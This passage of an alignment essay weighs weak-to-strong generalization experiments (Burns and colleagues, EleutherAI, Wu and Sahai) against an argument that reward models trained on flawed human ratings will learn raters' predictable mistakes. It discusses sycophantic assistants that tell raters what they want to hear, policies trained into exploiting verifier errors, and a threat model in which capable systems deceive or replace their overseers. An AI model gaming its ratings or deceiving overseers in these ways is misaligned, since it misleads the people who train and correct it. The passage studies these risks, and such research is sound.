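The critic in the thread cited these experiments as good news because larger students kept improving while the supervisor stayed the same. That is true of the language tasks, but the reward-model result is more relevant to human ratings, and it is much worse. Errors copied from the supervisor probably explain some of the shortfall, though perhaps not all of it. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the comparisons often rose and then fell during a single pass through the data. The student had seen each example only once, so it could not have been memorising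 labels through repetition and was apparently learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

### How many errors the student copied

The defender of item 20 estimated how many of a student's errors came from its supervisor, using figures read off the graphs for the language tasks:

| Supervisor's label | Share of examples | Student agrees with the label | Student's errors, as a share of all examples |
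|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

By these figures, the student is wrong about 34% of the examples, and 28 of those 34 percentage points come from examples where it agrees with a wrong label. The defender concluded that copied errors were already the main obstacle to better performance, but warned that the estimate was rough.

Another commenter objected that agreement doesn't prove copying. The estimate assumes that the student would have answered all of these questions correctly if the labels had been right. But some questions are hard for both models. Models of similar size make similar predictions even when both learn from correct labels, and in that case none of the student's errors are due to the supervisor. If a question has only two possible answers, a student and supervisor that both get it wrong must give the same answer, whether or not the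 student copied.

The objection is right, and the copy trained on correct labels provides the missing comparison. Suppose that this copy is wrong about 10% of the examples that the supervisor labels correctly and about 35% of those that the supervisor labels wrongly. These errors make up 6% and 14% of all examples, so the copy's accuracy is 80%. The corresponding figures for the student are 6% and 28%, so the supervisor's labels lower its accuracy by 14 points and account for about 41% of its errors. The defender's method would attribute 82% of the student's errors to copying the supervisor. The figures for the copy are invented, but they show why the gap recovered is a better measure than agreement.

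Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's wrong labels, even though training pushed all students to reproduce them. The critic saw this as evidence that more capable networks do not learn a supervisor's errors more faithfully. It is good evidence for the errors and students in the study. The lower agreement arises partly because larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so they have fewer in common with the supervisor.

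Another commenter thought the trend could reverse. Performance depends on how quickly a student learns the errors relative to the task, and both speeds change with its size. If developers stop training at the right moment, performance on most tasks probably need not fall as students get larger, but it may stop improving. The commenter expected worse results where feedback depends on outcomes, such as in games with bugs that a player can exploit. Some of the arithmetic policies that Egashira and colleagues trained are examples of this.

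### When the errors are easy to predict

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues changed how easily the student could predict the supervisor's errors. In one test they added the supervisor's answer to each question, phrased as someone's opinion, so that the student could easily imitate it. The student then recovered much less of the gap. In other tests they fitted a simple classifier to the strong model's features and compared random errors with errors that the classifier could reproduce exactly. The result depended on the structure of the errors as well as their number.

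This matters for human raters because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A large model has probably learned little about which questions a particular small model gets wrong, but it may have learned a great deal about what people find convincing. Burns and colleagues recognise this difference and warn that future models may imitate their supervisors more easily than the student models in their experiments did. Their main results are therefore probably too optimistic about human errors.

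A 2025 essay, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argues that with enough data, a strong student should learn to imitate its weak teacher. Theorists have shown that the student can outperform the teacher if it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. But if the student is strong enough and the teacher is weak enough, the student will eventually be able to fit those mistakes, and its advantage should then disappear.

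In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025), Wu and Sahai study a simplified student classifier that has more weights than examples and learns from a teacher whose labels are barely better than guessing. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalises successfully or ends up guessing. In related linear models, a student gains more if it relies on different features from its teacher's, and its advantage shrinks as the number of weakly labelled examples grows.

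EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also ran weak-to-strong experiments and found that students recovered part of the gap on all but four datasets, where every model was almost perfect and there was hardly any gap to recover. The researchers also describe a second round of training, in which the student corrects the labels it was trained on and a fresh copy of the model learns from the corrected labels. Even if the copy reproduces these labels exactly, it should do no worse than the first student. But the second round can't remove an error that the first student has already learned.

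### Which steps of the argument the experiments test

Good evidence supports the first step of item 20. Raters favour assertive answers and answers that agree with the user, and the resulting mistakes are predictable from the text. The second step follows mathematically wherever such mistakes are common enough to affect the ratings, because a prediction that left them out would fit the ratings less well.

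Label-noise experiments test the third step most directly, and they support it only in part. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST repeated many of the systematic errors, but student models on language tasks often did much better than their supervisors. How many of the errors a network copies depends on what it has already learned, how long it trains and how easily it can predict them. Most of the cases that researchers have measured therefore don't meet Yudkowsky's condition that the system learns "perfectly". The condition may become more realistic, because a model that predicts people better comes closer to meeting it.

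A developer can try to avoid the problem by training a reward model on a small number of comparisons that experts have carefully checked. The labels would then contain few errors, but experts can only check comparisons they understand, so the reward model would have to generalise from those to harder ones. That is a separate problem from learning despite wrong labels, and the usual weak-to-strong experiments combine the two.

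The fourth step is about what happens when a capable system maximises the scores, and experiments with digit labels provide almost no evidence about it. The verifier experiments are more relevant, because they show that training can turn a rare error into a policy's usual behaviour. But in those experiments an arithmetic model stopped doing arithmetic, which anyone with the right answers could see, and none of the policies had any way to deceive or replace the people running the experiment.

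A small average loss would not refute the fourth step either. If a system makes a disastrous mistake in one action out of a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand actions without one. Systematic mistakes aren't independent, so they could be rarer overall but occur together in one kind of situation.

Simplicia is reassured that researchers can study these failures now, while the systems are too weak to do great harm. Doomimir answers that errors shared by raters and developers are the ones nobody notices. MIRI's list predicts that some problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous. If so, experiments on current systems can't settle the last step. That step depends on separate claims about the goals and abilities of future systems, and someone can reject those claims but still accept the first three steps. Simplicia is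 close to this position, since she expects assistants that tell raters what they want to hear, and considers that a problem but not necessarily a fatal one.
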